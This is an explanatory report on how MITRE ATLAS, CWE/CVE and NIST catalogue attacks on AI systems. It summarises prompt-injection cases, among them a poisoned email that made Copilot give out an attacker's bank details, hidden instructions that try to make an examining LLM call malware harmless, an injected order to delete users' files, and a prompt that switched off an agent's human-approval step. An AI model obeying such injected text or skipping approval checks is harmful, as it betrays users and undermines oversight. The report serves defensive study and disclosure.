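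Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, launched its own catalogue of attacks in October 2024, using ATLAS as the base. In 2025 MITRE added eight of Zenity's techniques to ATLAS, along with several sub-techniques and a case study, as described in Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*. The case study was a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. Zenity's researchers sent an email designed so that Copilot would retrieve it when an employee asked for a supplier's bank details. Copilot then gave the employee the attacker's account number and cited a genuine-looking file as its source.

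Zenity had developed all eight techniques from the details of this one attack. They include finding out which sources the assistant searches, writing text that it will retrieve, hiding instructions from human readers, and manipulating the parts of an answer that make it look trustworthy. Listing them separately is useful because a defender could intervene at each one. But the number of techniques in ATLAS is a poor measure of the number of attacks, because a single well-documented demonstration can add more entries than a fraud that cost its victims millions.

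The biggest change for agents came in September 2025, when MITRE and Zenity added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. Several involve what an agent stores. For example, an attacker may plant false information in an agent's memory to affect later conversations, or search its configuration for passwords. In October MITRE added Lateral Movement, the tactic of spreading from one system to others, and noted that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

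In the September release, MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Products had changed and the word "plugin" was out of date, which was largely why OWASP had dropped its plugin entry the year before. The new name is more accurate too. WebPilot and Expedia's plugin both worked as designed in the 2023 leak. Nobody had compromised them, but an attacker could decide when ChatGPT used them.

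MITRE added the agent techniques before publishing its own case studies of them. The only new case in the September release seems to have been one about phishing websites. The case study on planting false memories in ChatGPT dates from November, although Embrace the Red had demonstrated the attack in 2024. For a few weeks, therefore, ATLAS listed memory poisoning without a case that showed how it worked. MITRE requires evidence for a technique before adding it, but does not need to have written up that evidence first.

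By May 2026, the Secure AI project had helped add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Those techniques and sub-techniques are a large share of the catalogue, which had 112 in September 2025. The project had also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and helped produce its first Rapid Response Report, a quick analysis of a new incident.

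### How many of the attackers were criminals?

In the July 2026 data, MITRE labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Of the first 66 cases, 18 are incidents and 48 are exercises. The proportions are similar for the 45 cases entered by the end of 2025, with 14 incidents and 31 exercises.

Not every incident was a crime, either. MITRE does not sort them by motive, but its descriptions are detailed enough for a rough count.

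| Who was responsible | Incidents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, or unknown attackers who behaved like them | 11 | Two frauds against face-recognition checks; a deepfake tool for opening false accounts; disguised phishing sites; theft of access to LLMs; theft of computing power; sale of tools for making illicit images; four cases of malicious code in AI models or software |
| Spies | 2 | Malware that used an LLM to write its commands; malware that received its orders through OpenAI's service |
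| AI companies | 1 | Three Chinese laboratories that, according to Anthropic, trained models on the answers of its model Claude |
| Researchers | 1 | Access to the source code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company |
| Internet users | 1 | The manipulation of Microsoft's chatbot Tay |
| Unclear | 2 | The flooding of VirusTotal; an unfinished piece of malware |

About one case in six is a crime. Two of these were large frauds that did not involve generative AI. In the most expensive fraud, two people in China fooled a tax office's face-recognition system and collected $77 million through false invoices. In California, a man wearing a series of wigs got past an identity check and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.

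None of the 18 incidents is a successful indirect prompt injection, although more than a dozen of the exercises demonstrate one. Two incidents came close. The unfinished malware contained a message telling any LLM that examined it to report it as harmless, but this failed on the models that the security company Check Point tested. In July 2025 someone inserted an instruction into Amazon's coding assistant that told it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the code to customers before noticing, and only a syntax error stopped it from running. This attacker had changed the product's own code, whereas an indirect injection plants text for a model to read.

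Criminals may have used prompt injection in attacks that were never made public. Victims still had the reasons for silence that Musser and colleagues described, and companies can now report incidents confidentially through the website that Secure AI set up. But by this count, the public evidence for prompt injection, the most discussed attack on LLM applications, came overwhelmingly from people who were looking for it.

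Those people also had reasons to publish. In 2025 the security company Trend Micro advertised that ATLAS had accepted its case study, and noted that ATLAS had accepted only 31 since 2020. The case was useful, because the company's researchers had found more than 1,000 AI models in storage that the owners had left open to the internet. But a catalogue that depends on such contributions will tend to cover famous products and attacks that make a good story. Embrace the Red alone supplied five of the 48 exercises, against products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

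Some of the newer incidents involve attackers using AI more than attacking it. In one, malware that Ukrainian authorities attributed to a Russian state group used an LLM to write its commands, but the attack was otherwise an ordinary one on a government. Such cases fit better in ATT&CK, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that catalogue describes new techniques involving AI, as well as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The two catalogues now overlap in subject as well as layout.

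### Cisco's criticisms

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, called ATLAS one of the most comprehensive efforts of its kind. But they wrote that it relies on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones, and that companies have to combine it with other frameworks because it prescribes no controls. They also saw gaps in its coverage of agents, harmful content, and attacks that use images or sound. Cisco was presenting its own framework as the more complete alternative.

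The complaint that ATLAS covers only documented attacks is partly right. MITRE cannot list an attack that nobody has tried, and the plugin leak took about six months to get from a blog into the catalogue. A company designing a new kind of agent also needs to consider attacks that have no precedent. But most ATLAS cases are exercises, which reduces the problem because the catalogue can include attacks that only researchers have carried out. Researchers had demonstrated indirect prompt injection against Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and MITRE published the case that autumn without waiting for a criminal to use it. Readers who want to know what attackers actually do have to check how each case is labelled, since most show only what is possible.

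Cisco's assessment of how ATLAS covers agents was out of date when it appeared in December 2025. In a table comparing frameworks, Chang and colleagues gave ATLAS a "No" for its coverage of multiple agents and tools, although three months earlier MITRE had added 15 entries on agents and renamed an older one "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The "No" was more justified for systems in which several agents work together, since the new entries mostly concern a single agent with its memory, settings and tools.

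ATLAS had 26 mitigations by September 2025, and MITRE has since added more for agents, such as asking the user to confirm an action once untrusted text has reached the model. Some are quite specific. The entry on red teams, from July 2026, explains how to plan a test, when to stop it and what to do with the results. But MITRE does not require any of these measures, rank them or set a level of protection that would be enough. A security team can look up which defences might work against a technique, but it has to decide which ones to adopt.

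## CWE and CVE: fitting AI flaws into software vulnerability records

ATLAS describes attacks in general, so a company cannot use it to check whether a product it runs has a particular flaw. Security teams rely on CVE numbers for that. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server on a machine, matches it to CVE-2017-9788 and recommends a newer version. A flaw without a number is easy to overlook. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in a national database that accepts only flaws with CVE numbers.

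This routine assumes a product with identifiable versions, a flaw that breaks a security guarantee and, usually, somebody who can issue a fix. An LLM's tendency to follow injected text fits none of these assumptions well. Suppose a company builds an email assistant on another company's model, and a stranger's email gets the assistant to forward private messages. The faulty product could be the assistant, which gave the model access to the mailbox, or the model, which followed the stranger's text. Other LLMs might well have followed it too, in which case a CVE number for this model would describe a property of LLMs in general. A version number may not help, because companies change hosted models without telling users. It is also unclear which guarantee failed, since the model continued the text it received, as designed, and its developer may never have promised that it would ignore instructions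 in emails. The assistant's developer can restrict forwarding, but there is no reliable patch for the model itself.

### The CERT/CC thought experiment

In October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They considered learning algorithms, the mathematical procedures that produce models, separately from the trained models. Some of the group worked at the university's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates the response to newly found software flaws.

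CERT/CC had already published a note about an algorithm, gradient descent, which is the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. In it, CERT/CC warned that attackers could make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers of the attackers' choice. The note had no CVE number, but Spring and colleagues found that the rules would have allowed one. The CVE Program, which MITRE runs, left the definition of a vulnerability largely to the organisations that assign the numbers, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). It had already given a number to a weakness in another algorithm, MD5, which is used in cryptography.

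When a communications protocol gets a CVE number, its designers are clearly responsible for fixing it, but nobody is responsible for gradient descent in that way. Researchers had also quickly found holes in most of the proposed defences. Systems that used the algorithm would probably inherit its number, so a scanner could flag a large share of machine-learning products when their owners had no update to install. Spring and colleagues thought a trained model was "fairly clearly a product" and could have a number, though this would cause other problems.

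Spring and colleagues still thought CVE numbers would help by giving researchers and security teams something in common to discuss. Researchers might learn, for example, that an intruder who can alter a file is rarely limited to tiny changes. They also noticed that MITRE's CWE had only one entry on attacks on machine learning, for recognition systems that mishandle deliberately altered input. A taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard listed 11 kinds of deliberate attack, which suggested that at least ten entries were missing.

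### Two weakness entries for generative AI

MITRE published its first CWE entry on generative AI, CWE-1426, in July 2024. It covers applications that fail to check a model's output against their own security, privacy or content rules, much like OWASP's Insecure Output Handling. But MITRE discourages using it to label CVE records, because an analyst could apply it to almost any bad output, even when the underlying mistake is an older one with its own entry. For example, if an application runs a database command that an LLM wrote from a user's request, the SQL injection label may be more useful to whoever has to fix the flaw. MITRE expected to revise the entry as researchers came to understand these flaws better.

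CWE-1427 covers prompt injection, and MITRE allows its use for CVE records. MITRE's *CWE-1427* credits the submission to Max Rattray of Praetorian, a security company, on 21 June 2024. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a vulnerability database run from Luxembourg, also credits two contributors who had proposed entries on prompt injection in March and August 2023, parts of which MITRE used. The CWE AI Working Group then commented on many parts of the draft over several meetings. Robust Intelligence (2024), one of the outside companies working with MITRE on AI submissions, wrote that September that more releases would follow. MITRE published CWE-1427 in version 4.16 of the list on 19 November 2024, 20 months after the earliest submission.

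MITRE defines this weakness as a product building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell users' input from the developer's instructions. This definition places the mistake in the application, which makes the entry practical for CVE records. However, MITRE classes the weakness under command injection and calls it "improper neutralization", which implies that a careful developer could make the input harmless. David C warned against that expectation.

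MITRE's advice is much better in the first of its two examples than in the second. In the first, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. After the second entry's number, a user adds an instruction to write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. The programmer can prevent this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. This fix is sound only because the program needs nothing more than a number, and it would not work for an email assistant, which has to accept ordinary sentences.

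In the second example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals it when a user asks. In the corrected version, MITRE instructs the model to refuse such requests and considers the risk "significantly mitigated". Goodside tried a similar defence on GPT-3 in 2022, and it failed. MITRE also gives better advice, which is to keep secrets out of the prompt.

MITRE also cautions that a different label may be right for jailbreaks, or when an application wrongly trusts third-party text, as in indirect prompt injection. Yet in its description of the weakness, MITRE tells developers to treat any outside source that may contain untrusted data as potentially malicious. Analysts could therefore disagree about whether the entry covers an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

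### Thirty-two records

In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 CVE records with the CWE-1427 label. One appears to be a mistake, since it concerns how an IBM operating system calls a library and does not mention an LLM. The equivalent page in another database, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, listed 19 in mid-October, so the label was still rare but its use was growing fast. For comparison, 48,171 CVEs of all kinds were reported in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

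| Product | What an attacker could do | Remedy given in the record |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab, a platform for software development | Insert text into an AI agent's instructions, possibly causing commands to run in other users' names | Install a fixed version |
| Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's add-ons for AI agents | Run Python code without the human approval that the agent should ask for | Install version 0.8.5 |
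| Kiro Web, Amazon's online development environment | Run commands in a subscriber's environment | None needed, because Amazon changed the service |
| MoviePilot, a media manager | Run commands on the host machine through instructions hidden in web pages or torrent data | None given |
| REMS, monitoring software from OpsTree | Read the assistant's hidden system prompt | None given |

All five products are applications or tools for building them, not models. The repairs can also be ordinary. In Strands Agents Tools, a prompt could turn off the request for human approval by passing a setting through a second tool, which Amazon fixed in the new version. The models people use with the tools are presumably as easy to trick as before, but a trick can no longer remove the approval step this way. CVE seems to work well for prompt injection when a developer can repair the software around the model.

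The record for REMS shows how much depends on the CNA's judgement. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE number, treated a system prompt leak as a medium-severity vulnerability, but OWASP says in its list that such a leak is not the real risk.

The 32 records suggest that CNAs seldom use the prompt injection label, but they don't show that prompt injection is rare. The label has existed only since November 2024, and MITRE's caution leads to some indirect injections being filed elsewhere, although VulnCheck used it for MoviePilot, a clear case of indirect injection. Analysts may also label the result of an attack and leave out its cause. In one of MITRE's examples, prompt injection in a program library lets an attacker run Python code, and someone could reasonably file that under code injection alone. Many other flaws never receive a CVE number. A security team searching the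 CVE list by this label will therefore miss many relevant flaws.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, classified about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 without depending on such labels. Maugeri built a system of AI agents to sort the records, with some agents proposing classifications and others criticising them. Around 1.57 per cent of the records, or roughly 2,000, related to AI. Two-thirds of these were traditional flaws in software for building or running AI. The remaining third, about 0.52 per cent of all the records, involved attacks of the kind in NIST's taxonomy. Most of the growth in these records came from 2024 onwards. Some classes in the taxonomy had very little coverage.

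These figures are rough, especially for the smallest group. If the agents wrongly flagged one ordinary record in 200, they would produce about 640 false cases, almost as many as the roughly 670 that Maugeri found. CVE records also tend to be short, and Maugeri recommends that future studies add the full security advisories. The larger share of traditional flaws is more believable, because a missing permission check in an AI tool is much easier to recognise and report than a poisoned model.

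### A playbook that stayed a draft

Few people involved in CVE wanted to exclude AI. After a conference in Raleigh in spring 2024, the program's Board held a workshop where participants applied the proposed new rules for CNAs to examples of supposed AI vulnerabilities. They concluded that "there is no reason that we cannot assign CVE IDs" to vulnerabilities in LLMs, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 17 April. But they still had to decide which flaws in an LLM counted as vulnerabilities.

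The CVE AI Working Group, which is separate from the CWE group, grew out of informal meetings after the conference. According to the CVE Program's notes for 21 August 2024, a Board member asked whether the Board wasn't supposed to vote on new groups, and the Board then requested a charter. The group considered flaws in AI tools straightforward. It was less sure whether poor output could be a vulnerability, for example when an organisation asks business questions of a model trained on medicine and gets bad answers. It also did not know how to record the version of a service that changes every day.

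The program's new rules did not answer these questions. At a workshop in October 2024, Art Manion described the rules as technology-neutral and open to AI, and stressed the importance of judgement, according to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024). The AI group surveyed its members about which cases should get a CVE number and reported "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January. The group was also still working out how CVE guidance should distinguish a model from a system.

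In December 2024 the CVE Board asked about getting the group's findings by its first meeting in January. The group was still writing when the Board met on 8 January. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe a plan to publish blog posts first, so that the eventual guidance would not surprise people. The group planned to review a first draft of an "AI Playbook" in May 2025, along with a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records.

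The playbook was still a draft on 1 October 2025, when the group presented it to the Board. It covered prompt injection and flaws in how programs load model files, which can let a malicious file run code. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. According to the CVE Program's minutes, Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and asked for a more precise distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits.

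The program does not appear to have published the playbook by December 2026. More than 700 people registered for its public forum on AI that July, but the notes in CVE Program (2026) do not mention the playbook. The forum instead addressed the surge in reports from people using AI to find flaws in other software. Some participants were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, many of them duplicates or false alarms. This may help explain why the playbook received less attention, though the program has given no reason.

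### Models, applications and hosted services

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues more fully for the group's view of where the problems lie. Before giving a model a CVE number, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. For instance, an attacker who copies a model through repeated queries is exploiting a service that allows unlimited queries or reveals too much in its answers, while the model itself is working normally.

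NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault is in the application that passes it unsafe queries. The comparison is weaker for prompt injection, because the application's developer has no equivalent of a parameterised query. But NVIDIA makes a good practical point that a security team can't act on a CVE record about a model's exposure to attacks that affect every model, whereas a record about an application can direct the team to an update.

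NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. PoisonGPT would qualify because it was a specific file that users could identify and delete. More exceptions may be justified, because models differ in how easily an attacker can exploit them. According to Amazon's record for Kiro Web, the attack worked in combination with particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon fixed the application, so the CVE number belongs to the application, but a developer using one of those models in another product would want the same information.

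Hosted services raise the question of whether a flaw needs a CVE number when customers have nothing to install. OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, announced in November 2025 that it would generally assign numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its servers. It also excluded jailbreaks and false statements by its models, for which it has other reporting channels. Under this policy, the 2023 ChatGPT plugin leak would probably not have received a number, even though MITRE thought it important enough to include in ATLAS.

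Amazon, by contrast, published a CVE record in November 2026 for Kiro Web, which runs on Amazon's own servers. The record gave the affected period, 18 May to 30 October, instead of version numbers. This seems better for customers than OpenAI's policy of leaving out records that they cannot act on by updating, because a company that used Kiro Web in those months can check whether anyone ran commands in its environment. Since the two companies' approaches differ, their CVE counts don't show which is more secure.

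### The flaw in Ray

Disagreement can be just as damaging when no model is involved. Ray is a tool for large AI workloads, and MITRE added its hijacking to ATLAS in 2024 under the name ShadowRay. Ray accepted computing jobs without checking whether the sender had permission to submit them. According to Colter and colleagues, security scans left this flaw out because people disputed whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Over seven months, attackers ran their own jobs on other organisations' machines, stole sensitive information and mined cryptocurrency. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion.

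Ray is ordinary, versioned software, and a permission check is a familiar kind of fix. The disagreement was about whether Ray's developers had ever promised that it would keep out unauthorized users. NVIDIA's advice to assign CVEs to frameworks would not have settled this, because Ray is a framework and its status was still disputed.

The CVE Board discussed permanently disputed records at its October 2025 meeting. According to the CVE Program, some members suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision, while others preferred to show both sides in the record and let users decide. Showing both sides is fairer to a supplier who has good reasons to object. But users can decide only if they see the record, and in Ray's case the scanners did not show them the problem.

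### A separate system for AI flaws

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, agree with NVIDIA that much of what goes wrong with models does not fit CVE, but they want to record it elsewhere. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope of a model's design, which includes social bias as well as security problems. For instance, a model might pass an independent bias audit but later prove unfair to a group the auditor never examined. The people affected need to know, even though no attacker has broken in.

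Cattell and colleagues also argue that AI flaws need a different kind of evidence. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, and even thousands may only call for routine retraining. A report is valuable when it describes an easy way to get any message past the filter. Outsiders may be unable to reproduce a problem in a hosted model after the company changes the model, and they cannot see which version they are using.

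Their proposed system would start from an extended model card, a document in which the developer states the model's purpose and limits. Someone who found a flaw would show that the model's behaviour departed from the card, with automated tests to help verify the claim, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Developers could write narrow cards to avoid responsibility, so Cattell and colleagues would let the scope expand to include common uses that the developer had not foreseen. The panel might have helped in a case like Ray's, where the two sides disagreed about what the product was supposed to do. But it would need money, expertise and the cooperation of the companies it judged, and CVE's own Board has found disputes hard to resolve even for conventional software.

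Ghosh later helped develop a more modest system that connects existing reporting channels. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways to report AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. MITRE's form for ATLAS had 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's had seven. Many researchers did not know where to report a flaw, and some jailbreaks ended up on social media. Anyone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to report it to each company separately.

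FLARE-AI is a single form that accepts any AI flaw, whether or not it involves an attacker. Longpre and colleagues worked on it with CERT/CC, MITRE and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It begins with a few questions to classify the problem, then shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. The person reporting can download the result or have it sent to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. Each recipient can apply its own rules, so they don't have to agree in advance on what counts as a vulnerability. But FLARE-AI cannot make recipients act on a report, and they may still reach different decisions about the same flaw.

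### AI companies as finders of flaws

By 2026 the CVE Program also had to deal with AI companies as a major source of vulnerability reports. In April, an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called for AI companies to be more closely involved in the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can assign CVE numbers to flaws they find with their models. The program feared that these companies would find more flaws than its existing processes could handle.

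Participants must have people check each finding and provide evidence that others can reproduce. They should also suggest a fix where possible. If a product's supplier is a CNA, the AI company cannot assign the CVE number. Any other supplier can choose a CNA, but if no CNA has published a record after 72 hours, the AI company may publish one. These rules suit flaws in conventional software, but the pilot includes no guidance on when a model's own behaviour should get a number.

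One rule could cause trouble in cases like Ray's. Participants should not assign a number if a flaw is exploitable only in an installation that is "unsupported or lacks meaningful real-world security relevance". This keeps out many trivial findings, which matters when AI can produce thousands of them. But suppliers decide which installations they support, and customers may run the software in other ways. An AI company that follows the rule too literally could leave out a flaw that attackers can already use.

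## NIST: a taxonomy of attacks and a risk profile for generative AI

NIST's guidance on AI is much more general than a CVE record, which a security team can use to deal with one flaw in one product. The guidance draws mainly on research papers, expert discussion and public comments. In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, which applies to all kinds of AI. It added a taxonomy of attacks in January 2024 and a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

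### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress told NIST to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST spent about 18 months on it and had done most of the work before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It published the framework two months later, when large numbers of people were only beginning to use generative AI.

The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation governs AI risk by setting policies and deciding who is responsible for it. It maps its risks by working out where it uses an AI system and what could go wrong there. It measures them, for example by testing the system, and manages them by deciding which to reduce, avoid or accept.

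NIST divides each function into numbered subcategories, which describe results and leave the method open. Many of them reappear in a companion document for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). Under Govern 1.6, for instance, an organisation should have a way to inventory its AI systems. A bank might build a database for this, and a small charity might use a spreadsheet. The framework is voluntary, so neither is required to keep an inventory.

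Security is a small part of the framework. "Secure and resilient" is one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI that NIST lists, and the others concern reliability, safety, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. The framework does not explain how people attack AI systems in enough detail for developers, who needed a different document for that.

### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

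NIST published its taxonomy, AI 100-2, in January 2024 and a second edition in March 2025. For the second edition, Vassilev and colleagues reviewed the research literature, talked to experts, did their own research and invited comments on a draft. An attack can therefore enter the taxonomy because researchers have studied it, even if nobody has used it against a real product. This makes the taxonomy broad but a poor guide to how common each attack is, although it has short sections on real-world evasion and poisoning. When Maugeri sorted CVE records into the taxonomy's classes, some classes were nearly empty.

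Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage in the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the ChatGPT plugin leak of 2023, for example, a web page caused ChatGPT to send a user's conversation to a stranger. The system was generative, and the attack happened during use rather than training. The attacker's goal was to obtain private information. The attacker could write a web page that ChatGPT would read, but could not alter the model or type into the user's conversation. They did not need to know the model's internals, since anyone could find out what worked by trying it.

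The attacker's knowledge matters most in the part of the taxonomy on predictive AI, which classifies things or forecasts outcomes. In a white-box evasion attack, the attacker knows the model's internal details and can calculate which small changes to an image will mislead it. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and observe the answers. Keeping a model secret is a limited defence because an attack developed on one model may also work on another. The Proofpoint attack relied on this, using a copy of the spam filter's model to find messages that would get past the original. The part on generative AI has no such section on attacker knowledge, perhaps because a prompt injection can consist of ordinary sentences.

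Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive and generative AI separately, although some attacks apply to both. They noted in 2025 that most industrial applications still used predictive AI. The table gives examples from their index.

| Category | What the attacker does | Examples for predictive AI | Examples for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Makes the system slow or useless | Data poisoning; inputs that waste energy or time | Data poisoning; prompt injection |
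| Integrity | Makes the system behave wrongly | Evasion; backdoor poisoning | Backdoor poisoning; prompt injection |
| Privacy | Obtains information that should stay private | Model extraction; membership inference | Membership inference; extraction of prompts or training data |
| Misuse | Gets around limits on what the system may be used for | None | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Tampers with a component that others will use | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

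In backdoor poisoning, an attacker trains a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a given record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. In model extraction, the attacker copies a model by sending it queries.

### What the second edition added

The second edition introduced an index that gives every attack an identifier. Prompt injection, for example, is NISTAML.018. The index lists 21 attacks, of which eight apply only to predictive AI, eight only to generative AI and five to both. Toolmakers and other standards bodies can use the identifiers to refer to an attack precisely, even if they have a different name for it.

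The numbering is inconsistent, though. Prompt injection has the same identifier, NISTAML.018, in all four categories where it appears, so a reader who sees that identifier in a report cannot tell whether the attacker stole data or made the system unusable. Model poisoning, which means tampering with the model itself, has a different identifier in each of its three categories, so anyone searching for material on it would need to know all three identifiers.

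The supply chain category describes how an attacker gets in, while the other categories (availability, integrity, privacy and misuse) describe what the attacker wants to achieve. PoisonGPT, the altered model that researchers uploaded to Hugging Face, could reasonably count as an integrity attack because it gave a false answer. But for generative AI, the index lists model poisoning only under supply chain, so a company that looked only at integrity attacks would miss it.

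The index also omits model extraction for generative AI, listing it only for predictive AI. OWASP's volunteers had considered it a risk for LLMs since 2023, and NIST itself recommended in its 2024 profile that companies test generative systems for it.

The second edition had two new authors from government institutes, Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. Two of the other four worked at Cisco, which later criticised ATLAS for its coverage of agents. NIST's taxonomy covered agents even less than ATLAS did, with a section of less than a page on their security.

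Vassilev and colleagues describe the range of effective attacks as wide and rapidly evolving, and write that attacks have become steadily more sophisticated and harmful. They also explain the limitations of widely used defences and discuss theoretical limits on how robust a model can be. The taxonomy therefore can't give developers a solution for every attack. They can look up the defences against indirect prompt injection, for example, but using all of them may not stop it.

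NIST (2026) took this idea further in June 2026 by announcing a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof extends reasoning from Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If a system needs continuous updates to stay secure, passing a security test once before release is weak evidence that it will be secure a year later.

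NIST released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and has a separate index for these, according to NIST (2026). Vassilev and colleagues left the abstract almost unchanged from the previous edition, except that they replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The public can comment until 18 December.

### A profile with a deadline

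The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, not failures that happen without an attacker, such as a model giving a wrong answer to an ordinary question. NIST's profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, covers both.

NIST began work on the profile in 2023 with a public working group, whose members contributed through an online workspace. They concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from and who has changed it).

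In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST 270 days to produce a companion to the framework for generative AI. NIST published a draft of this profile for comment in April 2024. Its editorial review board approved the final text on 25 July, and NIST published it the next day, on the deadline. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *NIST Issues AI Risk Management Guidance*, NIST released four AI documents under the order that day, three final and one in draft. Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), describes the profile as mandated by the president, though the mandate only required NIST to write it and companies were free to ignore it.

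NIST lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
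| Data Privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal and other sensitive data |
| Environmental Impacts | Harm from the energy and other resources that models consume |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform |
| Human-AI Configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, or become emotionally attached to it |
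| Information Integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale, including deliberate disinformation |
| Information Security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual Property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
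| Value Chain and Component Integration | Data, models and software that an organisation gets from others without proper checks |

The list is alphabetical, so a risk's position has no significance, unlike in OWASP's Top 10. It is also much broader than OWASP's list. Most of OWASP's entries would fit under NIST's categories of information security, data privacy or the value chain, and its entry on misinformation overlaps with NIST's confabulation. Several of NIST's other risks, such as environmental harm and copyright, have little to do with a security team's work. NIST expects organisations to decide which risks matter most to them, since a hospital that summarises patient records and a studio that generates images face different ones.

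Some commenters objected to the words "hallucination" and "fabrication" because these terms attribute human characteristics to a machine. NIST acknowledged the objection in a footnote to the final text and agreed that such language is itself a risk. NIST uses the term "confabulation", but does not say whether the comments influenced that choice.

### From a risk to an action

NIST suggests more than 200 actions for dealing with the 12 risks and assigns each action to a subcategory of the framework. An action's identifier shows its subcategory. MS-2.7-007, for example, is the seventh action under Measure 2.7, which covers security and resilience. Each action is tagged with the risks it addresses, and each subcategory lists the people likely to be involved, such as developers or procurement staff.

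NIST begins its discussion of information security with two dangers of generative AI. The technology can help attackers find flaws in other software, write code to exploit them or produce more convincing phishing messages. NIST noted in 2024 that LLMs could already do the first two for some vulnerabilities. Generative AI is also a new target, which attackers can exploit through prompt injection or data poisoning.

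NIST then leaves the reader to find the relevant actions across the four functions. The table shows how some of the actions tagged for information security would apply to a company that has built an email assistant on another firm's model.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.6-001 | Include generative AI systems in the inventory | Whether each feature that uses the model counts as a separate system |
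| GV-4.3-002 | Set the minimum contents of an incident report | Whether an email that tried and failed to hijack the assistant is an incident |
| MS-2.7-007 | Have a red team try several kinds of attack, including prompt injection | How many attacks to try, and how many may succeed before the company delays the launch |
| MS-2.7-009 | Regularly check that security measures still work | How often to check, and whether to repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model |
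| MG-2.4-004 | Set criteria for switching the system off, and review them regularly | How much harm is enough to justify this |

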